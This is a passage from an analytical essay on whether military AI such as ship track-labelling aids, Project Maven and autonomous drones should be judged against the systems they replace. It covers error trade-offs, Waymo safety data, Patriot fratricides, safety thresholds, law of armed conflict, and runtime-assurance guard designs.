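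A sample of the incumbent's failures cannot show that the new system is better overall, though they may be right about those two attacks. If the navy replayed only the 60 tracks that the incumbent got wrong, the new system would get 40 of them right and look far better than the incumbent. The test would miss the new system's 20 new mistakes, which are all on tracks that the incumbent labelled correctly. Replaying only the new system's 40 mistakes would be just as unfair to the new system.

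### False hostile calls and misses

The total treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the trial had 400 hostile tracks and 1,600 others, with far more hostile tracks than a patrol would meet so that testers could measure misses:

| | Incumbent | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False hostile calls (1,600 tracks) | 6 | 12 |
| Misses (400 tracks) | 54 | 28 |
| All mistakes | 60 | 40 |

Mistakes fall by a third, but false hostile calls double. Whether this is an improvement depends on what each kind costs. If a false hostile call is k times as bad as a miss, the incumbent's mistakes cost 6k + 54 and the new system's cost 12k + 28. These are equal when

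6k = 26, so k ≈ 4.3

If the navy considers a false hostile call more than about 4.3 times as bad as a miss, it should keep the existing system. Testing cannot determine this ratio, k, and commanders may set it differently for a ship under missile attack and a ship beside a busy air route.

The mix of tracks matters as much as the costs. On the patrol described earlier, only 10 tracks in 10,000 are hostile. If the error rates for hostile and other tracks stay the same, the two systems would do this:

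| Expected in 10,000 patrol tracks | Incumbent | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False hostile calls | 37 | 75 |
| Misses | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The system that made a third fewer errors than the other in the trial makes almost twice as many on patrol. The trial result holds only for the mix of tracks used there, which the navy chose for convenience. The same system is still the better choice on patrol if a miss is more than about 58 times as bad as a false hostile call. That is possible, because a miss can sink the ship, while the crew may catch a false call before firing.

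The doubling in false hostile calls is uncertain because it rests on few mistakes. Suppose both systems wrongly called the same 2 tracks hostile. The new system then made 10 false hostile calls that the incumbent avoided, and avoided 4 that the incumbent made. If the two systems were equally prone to false hostile calls, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. The evidence for a fall in misses is much stronger, because the new system avoided 36 of the incumbent's misses and added 10 of its own.

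### Showing that a replacement is no worse

A contractor could accurately report "no significant difference in false hostile calls", which people often mistake for evidence that the two systems are equal in that respect. A small enough trial will find no significant difference between almost any two systems. In this trial, the new system's rate was 0.375 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.83, so the result is compatible with no change and also with a rate more than three times the incumbent's.

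To show that a new system is acceptably close to the existing one, the navy needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening it will accept. The new system passes if the whole confidence interval for the worsening lies below the margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, the aid fails on false hostile calls, because the interval extends to 0.83. The true worsening could still be below 0.5 points, but the trial was too small to establish this.

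If the two systems are equally good and disagree as often as they did here, the navy would need about 2,750 non-hostile tracks for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin to 0.25 points would raise that to about 11,000. The navy should choose the margin before the trial, based on the harm extra mistakes would do, because afterwards it could choose one that the aid happens to meet.

This kind of test is useful when the AI has some other advantage, such as labelling tracks faster or freeing an operator for other work. However, it can allow the error rate to rise gradually over several updates. If each of four updates adds 0.4 percentage points to the rate of false hostile calls, each could pass when compared with the previous version, but together they would raise the rate from under 0.4% to almost 2%. The navy should therefore keep the original incumbent's results and compare each update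 with them as well.

### When the two systems cannot meet the same cases

A recorded track can go through both systems, but a system that steers a car or a drone changes what happens next, and nobody can refight last year's operations with different equipment. The alternatives control for less:

| Design | What it controls for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Paired trial | The difficulty of each case | A mix of cases unlike the field |
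| Random assignment to ships or days | Other differences, on average | Too few ships or days |
| Comparison with a benchmark rate | Amount of use, and whatever the benchmark matches | Different recording rules, users or equipment |
| Before and after | Features of the place that stay the same | Anything else that changed |

Random assignment is rare in war, because a commander who believes one system is better won't give the other to half the fleet. But if the navy has only enough new aids for half its ships, it could choose those ships at random with little downside.

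### Public figures on Project Maven

In the best-known military comparison, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) relayed these figures from Bloomberg.

The soldiers appeared to do much better than Maven, but York's account omits the number of images, how many other objects each side mistook for tanks, and whether both saw the same pictures. It also gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so nobody can tell how much of the drop to 30% was due to a weakness of Maven and how much to harder pictures. Testing Maven and the soldiers on the same pictures would have separated the two.

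The figures also leave out speed. York notes that Maven received far more data than people could sort unaided. If soldiers who spot 84% of the tanks in the images they view have time for only a fifth of the images, they find about 17% of all the tanks, while an algorithm that spots 60% and scans every image finds 60%. The benefit depends on how many false alarms the algorithm raises, since someone has to check them.

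Older figures for Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy one week into the first combat trials. Kraus, reviewing Manson's 2026 book on the programme, says the early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if they measure different things. For example, an algorithm that finds 80 of 100 real objects and makes 90 false detections has found 80% of the objects, but 53% of its detections are wrong.

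Those figures describe early models and are weak evidence about Maven now. Nobody appears to have published a newer comparison. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on its performance in the 2026 war with Iran. After the first three weeks, American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. At that pace, each percentage-point increase in the share of targets chosen wrongly adds 3 to 5 wrong targets a day.

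The newest public evidence is a before-and-after comparison from Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published by the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side:

| | Before | After |
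|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because strikes more than doubled, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. The last row corresponds to roughly 9 strikes before and at least 31 after. A gap that large would arise about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

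The design also can't isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Shabibi acknowledges that information about which strikes used Maven is classified. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, so they may have used it little for part of the "after" period. The figures count against confident claims that Maven saved lives in Somalia, but they can't show that it caused more deaths.

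A case in Shabibi's report shows how a recognition score can leave out the errors that matter. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile. A test of vehicle detection would still record a success for the AI and a miss for the existing system, because there was a vehicle. Only a trial of the whole decision, including the commander's part in it, would count the mistake.

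### What self-driving cars show about the comparison

Civil driving has much better data. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove themselves against people. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes

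3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, demonstrating that they are safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, for an 80% chance of success.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has only now covered about the shorter distance. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. At the national rate, there would be about three deaths over that distance with human drivers, which is too few for a useful comparison.

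Researchers therefore compare more frequent outcomes. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars had about 180 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020, so chance can't explain the difference. The rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 95% lower than the human benchmark, but this figure is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts.

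The ship's testers do the same thing when they count wrong labels because they cannot count wrongly fired missiles. This is sensible as long as frequent, minor outcomes tend to rise and fall with rare, severe ones, but we can't confirm this by counting only the minor outcomes.

Waymo can't pair its cars with human drivers, so the comparison depends on the benchmark. Its researchers build the benchmark from police records and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. This controls for distance, city and type of road but not for the driver or the car, so the benchmark average includes drunk drivers and old vehicles.

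Crash reporting also differs, because Waymo must report even minor contact, while people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. The human benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for this. Even without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The company's web page is not peer-reviewed, but its methods come from papers that are. The latest journal comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper on 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

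Dividing crashes by type is as useful as separating misses from false hostile calls. In Waymo's current figures, injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver hit the Waymo car.

Waymo's own researchers did the journal studies, so independent work counts for more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile (reported in Streetsblog USA, *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar*, 2026), which is very close to Waymo's figure.

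The two sources disagree, however, about which city had the larger reduction. The Institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 71% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The Institute's city figures appear to cover all police-reportable crashes, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent decisions about which crashes are reportable may explain the San Francisco result. Either way, the order of the two cities changed with the type of crash counted.

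*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that publish no mileage, but it can't show whether a fleet is safer. If 10% of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, compared with 30% for human drivers, the fleet might have had 1 such crash out of 10 or 20 out of 200. Military accident reports have the same limitation when nobody records how often the equipment was used.

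Driverless taxis can be compared with human drivers because police had recorded crashes, and states had estimated mileage, for decades before the first such taxi. Armed forces seldom have similar records of how often operators mislabel tracks. The navy therefore has to measure how often crews make errors with the existing aid while it is still installed and they still know how to use it.

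## When fewer errors than the existing system is not good enough

If the navy's trials show that an operator with the new aid gets 2% of labels wrong at sea, compared with 3% for the existing system, the case for installing the aid at once is strong, because each ship keeps making the extra errors until it has the aid. On a ship that follows 1,000 tracks a week, a year's delay adds 520 wrong labels. Across 20 such ships it adds about 10,400, and if one wrong label in 1,000 leads to a death, about ten people die because of the delay.

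People without AI can make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns of the dangers of autonomous weapons but accepts that autonomous systems may well outperform people under normal conditions. Anyone who wants to keep the existing system therefore has to identify a drawback of the AI that the two error rates don't measure.

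### More decisions can mean more mistakes

A staff that makes 100 targeting decisions a day and gets 3% of them wrong makes 3 mistakes a day. If AI lets the same staff make 1,000 decisions and get only 2% wrong, they make 20:

100 × 3% = 3

1,000 × 2% = 20

The error rate has fallen by a third, but the number of decisions has risen tenfold, so the staff make almost seven times as many mistakes. To stay at 3 mistakes a day, they would have to limit themselves to 150 decisions a day or cut their error rate to 0.3%.

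This objection doesn't apply to the ship's aid, because the amount of traffic determines how many tracks there are to label. Armed forces usually buy target-finding software to find more targets, so the objection does apply to that software.

The 2026 American campaign against Iran shows how fast targeting can become. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours from 28 February, according to Defense One (2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported more than 11,000 targets struck by 28 March (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026) and more than 13,000 by 6 April (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026), an average of about 340 a day. The defence website War on the Rocks puts the opening pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

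None of these figures gives an error rate, and the Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets were wrong. An error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong targets and 3% would mean 390, but no public evidence supports either rate.

Reports also differ on how many of the targets AI proposed. War on the Rocks says that CENTCOM used Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets for the first day. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026), relaying The Washington Post, puts the number at "hundreds". CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop.

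On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. One strike, however terrible, is not enough to establish the campaign's error rate.

Speed also leaves less time to check each target. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, claimed that 50 to 100 people had taken six months to plan for about 1,000 targets before the 2003 war, and that one person had since planned for twice as many in two weeks. If the claim is accurate, that person had about ten minutes per target even without sleeping. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he gave no records to support the claim.

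Supporters of the faster system can answer that the extra decisions are the benefit. If the old staff had made 1,000 decisions a day, they would have made 30 mistakes, compared with the faster system's 20. If a war requires 13,000 strikes no matter how quickly they are carried out, cutting the error rate from 3% to 2% reduces the mistakes from 390 to 260.

That answer is right if the faster system lets forces strike the same targets sooner, but not if it adds targets that nobody would otherwise have attacked. The Iran campaign offers little evidence that faster strikes shorten a war. By July, according to a report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. A slower campaign might have gone no better. But to judge whether AI reduces harm, commanders should compare total harm and ask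 what the additional strikes achieve, rather than compare only mistakes per decision.

### Mistakes that are new, repeated or open to exploitation

Even when the number of decisions stays the same, the new system may make different kinds of mistakes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an essay by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, illustrates this with the American Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

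In March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. According to Brookings, a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the lack of a friend-or-foe signal from the jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the airspace.

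On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the false track. Accounts of the operator's part differ. According to Scharre, the operator brought the battery to "ready", perhaps without realising that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. According to a 2019 report quoted by Brookings, the operator approved the system's recommendation without checking it independently.

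The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per observation. Patriots engaged 11 targets in the war and 2 were friendly aircraft, which is 18%, although with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over 60 batteries, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Real missiles were much rarer. The board's inquiry counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, though the Army had prepared for many more. With so few real missiles to engage, a system that was wrong in very few of its observations could still be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

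It also found that the friend-or-foe system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Army later required soldiers to engage aircraft in manual mode, but its manual says that soldiers typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The rule for aircraft would not by itself have protected the Tornado, because the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

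The Patriot used programmed rules, so these cases are evidence about automation in general. Learned models can make stranger mistakes. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which neural networks were shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and identified them as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Those networks are now old, but it is still hard for operators to watch for a mistake that no person would make.

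Copies of a model also repeat one another's mistakes. If ten ships each meet an airliner descending with a failed transponder, and each crew has an independent 3% chance of calling it hostile, the chance that five or more crews do so is about 5 in a million. Now suppose all ten ships use the same aid, and there is a 2% chance that it always mislabels this type of approach. The expected number of mistakes falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but the chance of five or more rises to 2%, because all ten ships would get the wrong label together. Real cases lie between these extremes, because crews share training and no two radars supply exactly the same data.

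An enemy who finds a weakness will use it as often as possible. In the paired trial described earlier, the existing system missed 13.5% of hostile tracks and the new system missed 7%. Suppose a red team then finds a trick that makes the new system miss 75% of the time and the existing system 20%. Once more than about 11% of hostile aircraft use the trick, the new system misses more hostile aircraft overall than the existing one.

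But the existing system has some of these weaknesses too. The old aid is also identical on every ship, and a clever pilot can deceive people as well as models. Once testers have checked an update, engineers can use it to correct a repeated mistake on every ship. Machines can also remove some kinds of human error. Brookings cites Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, who argues that an uncrewed vehicle can wait or move closer to confirm a threat instead of firing in self-defence, because no one is killed if it is lost.

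Widening the comparison is therefore usually the better response. Testers can report each kind of mistake separately and have a red team attack both systems. They also need to estimate how often copies of the AI system would fail together, which they can't learn from a trial of one copy.

### How much damage a failure does before someone stops it

Scharre separates the chance that a system fails from its damage potential, which is the harm it could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on the weapon, its surroundings, its speed and reach, how much ammunition it carries and how long people take to step in. Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical:

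| Weapon | Who selects the target | What one failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | A person, before launch | One wrong attack, near the intended radar, within about 4.5 minutes |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon, over a wide area | One wrong attack, at any point in a flight of over 2.5 hours |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person, for each shot | One wrong attack before the operator can halt the rest |
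| Autonomous drone | The drone, over a wide area | Wrong attacks until the missiles run out |

All four could carry the same sensor and targeting algorithm, and would then have the same error rate when shown the same radar.

In a hypothetical example, the drone that asks for approval fails on 1 mission in 100, and each time attacks one wrong target before the operator stops it. The autonomous drone fails on only 1 mission in 400, but then fires all eight of its missiles at wrong targets. Over 400 missions, the autonomous drone makes 8 wrong attacks and the other drone makes 4, even though the autonomous drone fails a quarter as often. If one software fault affects 20 autonomous drones at once, they could make 160 wrong attacks.

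A single decision can also matter more than thousands of ordinary ones, but a count of errors weights them all equally. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds, which the system misidentified as launches. Scharre notes that nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have responded if he had reported a real attack.

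Scharre's argument assumes that the person in control steps in when needed. The Patriot soldiers had the authority to reject a wrong classification but did not use it. Scharre acknowledges this, and says that handing a driver the wheel of an autonomous car at highway speed gives only an illusion of control.

A relative standard based on harm per mission is correct in principle, but trials can seldom measure the most damaging failures because they are rare. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the autonomous drone fails on no more than 1 mission in 400 takes about 1,200 missions without a failure. The drone's builders know without any trial that it carries eight missiles, which limits the damage it can do on one mission. When the failure rate is so uncertain, that limit may be the only part of the calculation that anyone can trust.

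### Thresholds that ignore the existing system

Safety engineers usually begin by asking how much risk is tolerable, regardless of what system is in place now. For example, hostile aircraft might approach the ship 10 times per deployment, and the navy might tolerate one unrecognised approach in 500 deployments. Without identification, all 5,000 approaches in those deployments would go unrecognised. The system therefore has to cut the risk 5,000-fold, by missing no more than 0.02% of hostile aircraft.

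The safety integrity levels mentioned earlier group such requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, tabulate them this way:

| Level | Failures when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

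The ship needs level 3. The new system misses 7% of hostile tracks, which is low enough for level 1, and the existing system misses 13.5%, which is too high for any level. The new system would almost halve the number of misses but still miss 350 times as many tracks as the navy can tolerate. In 2020, Lohn found a similar gap for image classifiers that already outperformed people.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, works differently. It grades each hazard by its severity and by how probable it is over the life of the system:

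| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic hazard is one that could cause death or permanent total disability. Under the standard's suggested figures, "occasional" means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and "improbable" means one below 1 in a million. The grade determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a service's top acquisition official can accept a high one.

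If the new aid cut the lifetime chance of firing on an airliner from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500, the hazard would still be classed as catastrophic in severity and occasional in probability, so the risk would still be rated high. Passengers would be safer, but a more junior official still could not approve the aid.

Because failure probabilities are hard to establish for software, the standard instead grades software by how severe the hazard is and how much control the software has. It demands the most rigorous analysis and testing for software that can cause a catastrophe by itself, and less for software that only informs an operator. The Patriot cases are a reason to be cautious about that distinction, because an operator who approves every recommendation adds no protection.

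Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers of replacing such thresholds with weaker ones. They argue that even during the Cold War, elected representatives, regulators and experts set the acceptable risks of nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. They say AI companies instead cite a race with China to justify faster adoption, and in effect decide for themselves how many deaths are tolerable.

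A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a threshold already set for a particular use. The paper also criticises Google DeepMind for describing safety cases as a source of targets, and developers generally for offering broad capability tests and red-teaming instead of tests for a specific military use. It rejects average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because machines fail in different and less predictable ways, and a system can do its task well on average while creating hazards that a person would not.

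The best answer to this charge is that a threshold applied only to the new system can keep a more dangerous one in use. If the navy rejects the new aid because it fails level 3, it keeps an existing aid that doesn't reach level 1. Regan and Davidovic (2023) wrote *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* before this charge was made, but they argue that testers should compare an AI weapon with the available alternatives instead of judging it in isolation. They also suggest that armed forces may have to accept some risk of failure, as long as the system fails without causing harm or endangering the wider operation.

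Established thresholds can themselves be based on comparisons with existing risks. Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who worked on nuclear weapons and power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year because that matched the everyday risks that people already accept. He compared nuclear power with those risks rather than with the equipment it would replace.

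Comparison with an existing system can help set safety standards, but it doesn't settle who should set them. A contractor that chooses the non-inferiority margin (how much worse the new system may perform than the old one), or how many misses are as bad as one false hostile call, is deciding how much harm is acceptable. The navy can reasonably use a comparison to choose between two imperfect systems, but someone accountable to the public should set a limit on harm that applies to both. If both exceed it, the navy can use the better one while it restricts the mission or looks for something safer.

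### Whether the law accepts a comparison

The law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm (precautions).

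One view is that comparing AI with human performance can help show that armed forces meet these duties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing their means and methods of attack. This already involves comparing options, so if a navy has two usable systems and good evidence that one mistakes fewer civilians for combatants, that evidence is a legal reason to prefer it. The law doesn't treat every honest mistake as a violation, so demanding perfection from AI would hold it to a stricter standard than people.

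Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* that armed forces should ask whether they can prove that a particular system, in a particular context, performs its task in line with their legal obligations. Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. For the obligation to distinguish civilians from combatants, this could mean testing the system on thousands of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive.

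The opposing view is that these duties apply to each attack and to the people who plan or decide on it. A commander who orders a strike on a school has to show that the decision was reasonable on the information available and that the staff took the feasible precautions. It is not a defence that the system is right 98% of the time and its predecessor was right 97% of the time. Matching the previous staff is not a defence either if they were careless. If AI speeds up targeting so much that staff skip checks they had time to make, they may breach their duty to take precautions even though their average accuracy has improved.

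Comparing error rates works least well for proportionality. Even if an algorithm correctly identifies a command post in a building next to a clinic, the attack may be unlawful because it would kill too many patients. Callahan agrees that no simple accuracy score can test for proportionality. He proposes using simulated scenarios to test whether a system suggests a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or no strike at all.

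Autonomy makes the judgement harder still. Scharre notes that a person launching a homing missile can consider the surroundings of one particular radar, while a person launching a loitering munition can only judge the likely civilian harm from attacking radars across a wide area. Even if the munition recognises radars with fewer errors, nobody has judged the likely harm from attacking each one.

Comparison with the existing system is therefore useful evidence when a state reviews a weapon before fielding it or chooses between two ways of identifying a target. It can't establish that a particular attack is lawful, because that depends on the facts of the attack and on what the people responsible did to check them.

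### When a relative standard is sound

A lower error rate than the incumbent's is a good reason to field an AI system if these conditions hold:

- The incumbent would really do the same job if the AI did not, and there is no safer third choice, such as leaving a doubtful target alone.
- The number of decisions stays about the same, or the comparison counts total harm.
- Testers have weighed each kind of mistake by the harm it does, and a red team has tried to exploit both systems.
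- Something other than a low failure rate limits the damage from one failure, including a failure that affects every copy.
- The system stays within a ceiling that someone accountable has set, and its users can still carry out their legal duties in each attack.
- Someone checks the results in service. Lewis told O'Connor that without assessing the effects of operations that use AI, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse.

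The ship's aid comes close to meeting these conditions, because the existing system already labels the same tracks and the crew still decide whether to fire. The navy would mainly need to find out how both systems perform against an enemy trying to deceive them, and whether the crew keep checking the labels.

Target-finding software in a campaign like the one against Iran can greatly increase the number of strikes, and many of the extra targets might not otherwise have been struck. Even if the Pentagon published figures showing that the software chose wrong targets less often than its human staff, it would also have to show how many strikes the software had added and what they had achieved.

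## What fail-safe design adds, and where it fails

If a navy needs a system before any trial can show that its dangerous errors are rare enough, it can try to limit the harm those errors do. Under fail-safe design, a system that detects a fault goes to a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a train that halts when something fails. The passengers are late, and the operator takes the train out of service.

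People often say "fail-safe" when they mean a different response to a fault:

| Design | After a fault, the system | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Goes to a harmless state | The learned aid shows "unknown" instead of a label |
| Fail-operational | Carries on with the whole job | A second aid, built separately, takes over |
| Graceful degradation | Does part of the job, or does it less well | The aid labels slow aircraft but not fast ones |
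| Human override | Does what a person then makes it do | The operator rejects the label or switches off the aid |

Fail-operational design usually costs the most, because it needs a second way to do the whole job that doesn't share the first one's faults. An airliner's flight controls need it because the plane can't stop in mid-air. A human override works only if someone notices the problem, understands it and acts in time, so a stop button doesn't make a system fail-safe.

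A state that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another. A label of "unknown" does no harm on a quiet patrol but may be disastrous when a missile is approaching. When the US Navy's drone boats idled, they presumably did what their designers intended, yet they endangered other vessels.

### Trusting a simpler component instead

In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, a fault, such as a design mistake, causes an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. If nothing corrects the error, the system may fail, meaning it departs from its expected behaviour. Engineers can avoid faults, correct errors before they cause failures, or ensure that failures are safe and plan how to recover from them.

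For critical systems such as flight controls, engineers rely mainly on avoiding faults. Testing can't demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion, so they also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine-learned components, because developers arrive at the components' behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples. They recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can analyse thoroughly. Engineers developed similar methods years ago for using off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

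A guard gives the navy less to prove. Suppose the ship's aid must never show a "hostile" label for an aircraft that correctly answers the electronic identity request. To prove this about the aid itself, testers would have to understand a model with a very large number of parameters. A guard can instead block the label whenever the correct answer arrives, so the crew will not see it even if the aid makes the mistake. The guard needs only one rule, and engineers can review every line of it.

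However, a guard covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent disasters came from unexpected interactions between parts that each worked as specified. They also accept that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, as a self-driving car's guard does to detect other vehicles. Learned components therefore still need to be made more reliable.

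### How runtime assurance works

Engineers call the usual arrangement runtime assurance, or the Simplex architecture. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to step in and guide the system to a fail-safe condition. It has four parts:

- An untrusted controller, such as a learned model, normally runs the system.
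- A monitor measures the system's state, such as its position and speed, many times a minute.
- A switching rule determines when the controller loses control.
- A trusted fallback, simple enough for engineers to verify, takes the system to a safe state.

The switching rule depends on which states are recoverable, meaning states from which the fallback could still prevent harm. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the controller does in between. If so, the controller keeps control; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

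A system that starts in a recoverable state will then be in one at every check, so the fallback can always rescue it. This holds for any controller, including a neural network, a random number generator or software that an enemy has corrupted, so testers don't need to know the controller's error rate. But it holds only if the monitor measures the state accurately, engineers have calculated the recoverable states correctly, and the fallback works.

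The monitor also has to act early enough. Suppose a drone boat travels at 15 metres per second and can slow down by 1.5 metres per second every second. Its monitor checks for obstacles every half second and takes another half second to hand over control, so the boat may travel for a full second before it starts to brake. To stop, it needs

15 × 1 + 15² / (2 × 1.5) = 90 metres

At 30 metres per second, the boat needs 330 metres to stop. If its sensors reliably detect fishing boats only within 250 metres, the monitor also has to keep its speed below about 26 metres per second, and lower still if the fishing boats are moving towards it. Above that speed, the boat could detect a fishing boat too late to stop.

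If engineers set the switching point too early, the fallback will interrupt many safe manoeuvres, but if they set it too late, a small measurement error can cause a collision. The Department of Defense guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. It also warns that runtime assurance makes a system more complex, uses computing power and needs its own verification. It suggests that machine learning could help detect anomalies, but a monitor that relied on machine learning would have some of the same problems as the component it checks.

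The guidebook presents runtime assurance largely as a way to test autonomous systems safely, because testers can try riskier behaviour when a fallback can recover the vehicle. The separate safety system on the X-62A served a similar purpose. The guidebook does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as the one on the ship, although much the same logic applies to them.

### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

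The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has guarded against pilots' mistakes for over a decade. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes how it works. Software compares the F-16's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground, the flight controls roll the jet upright and pull up.

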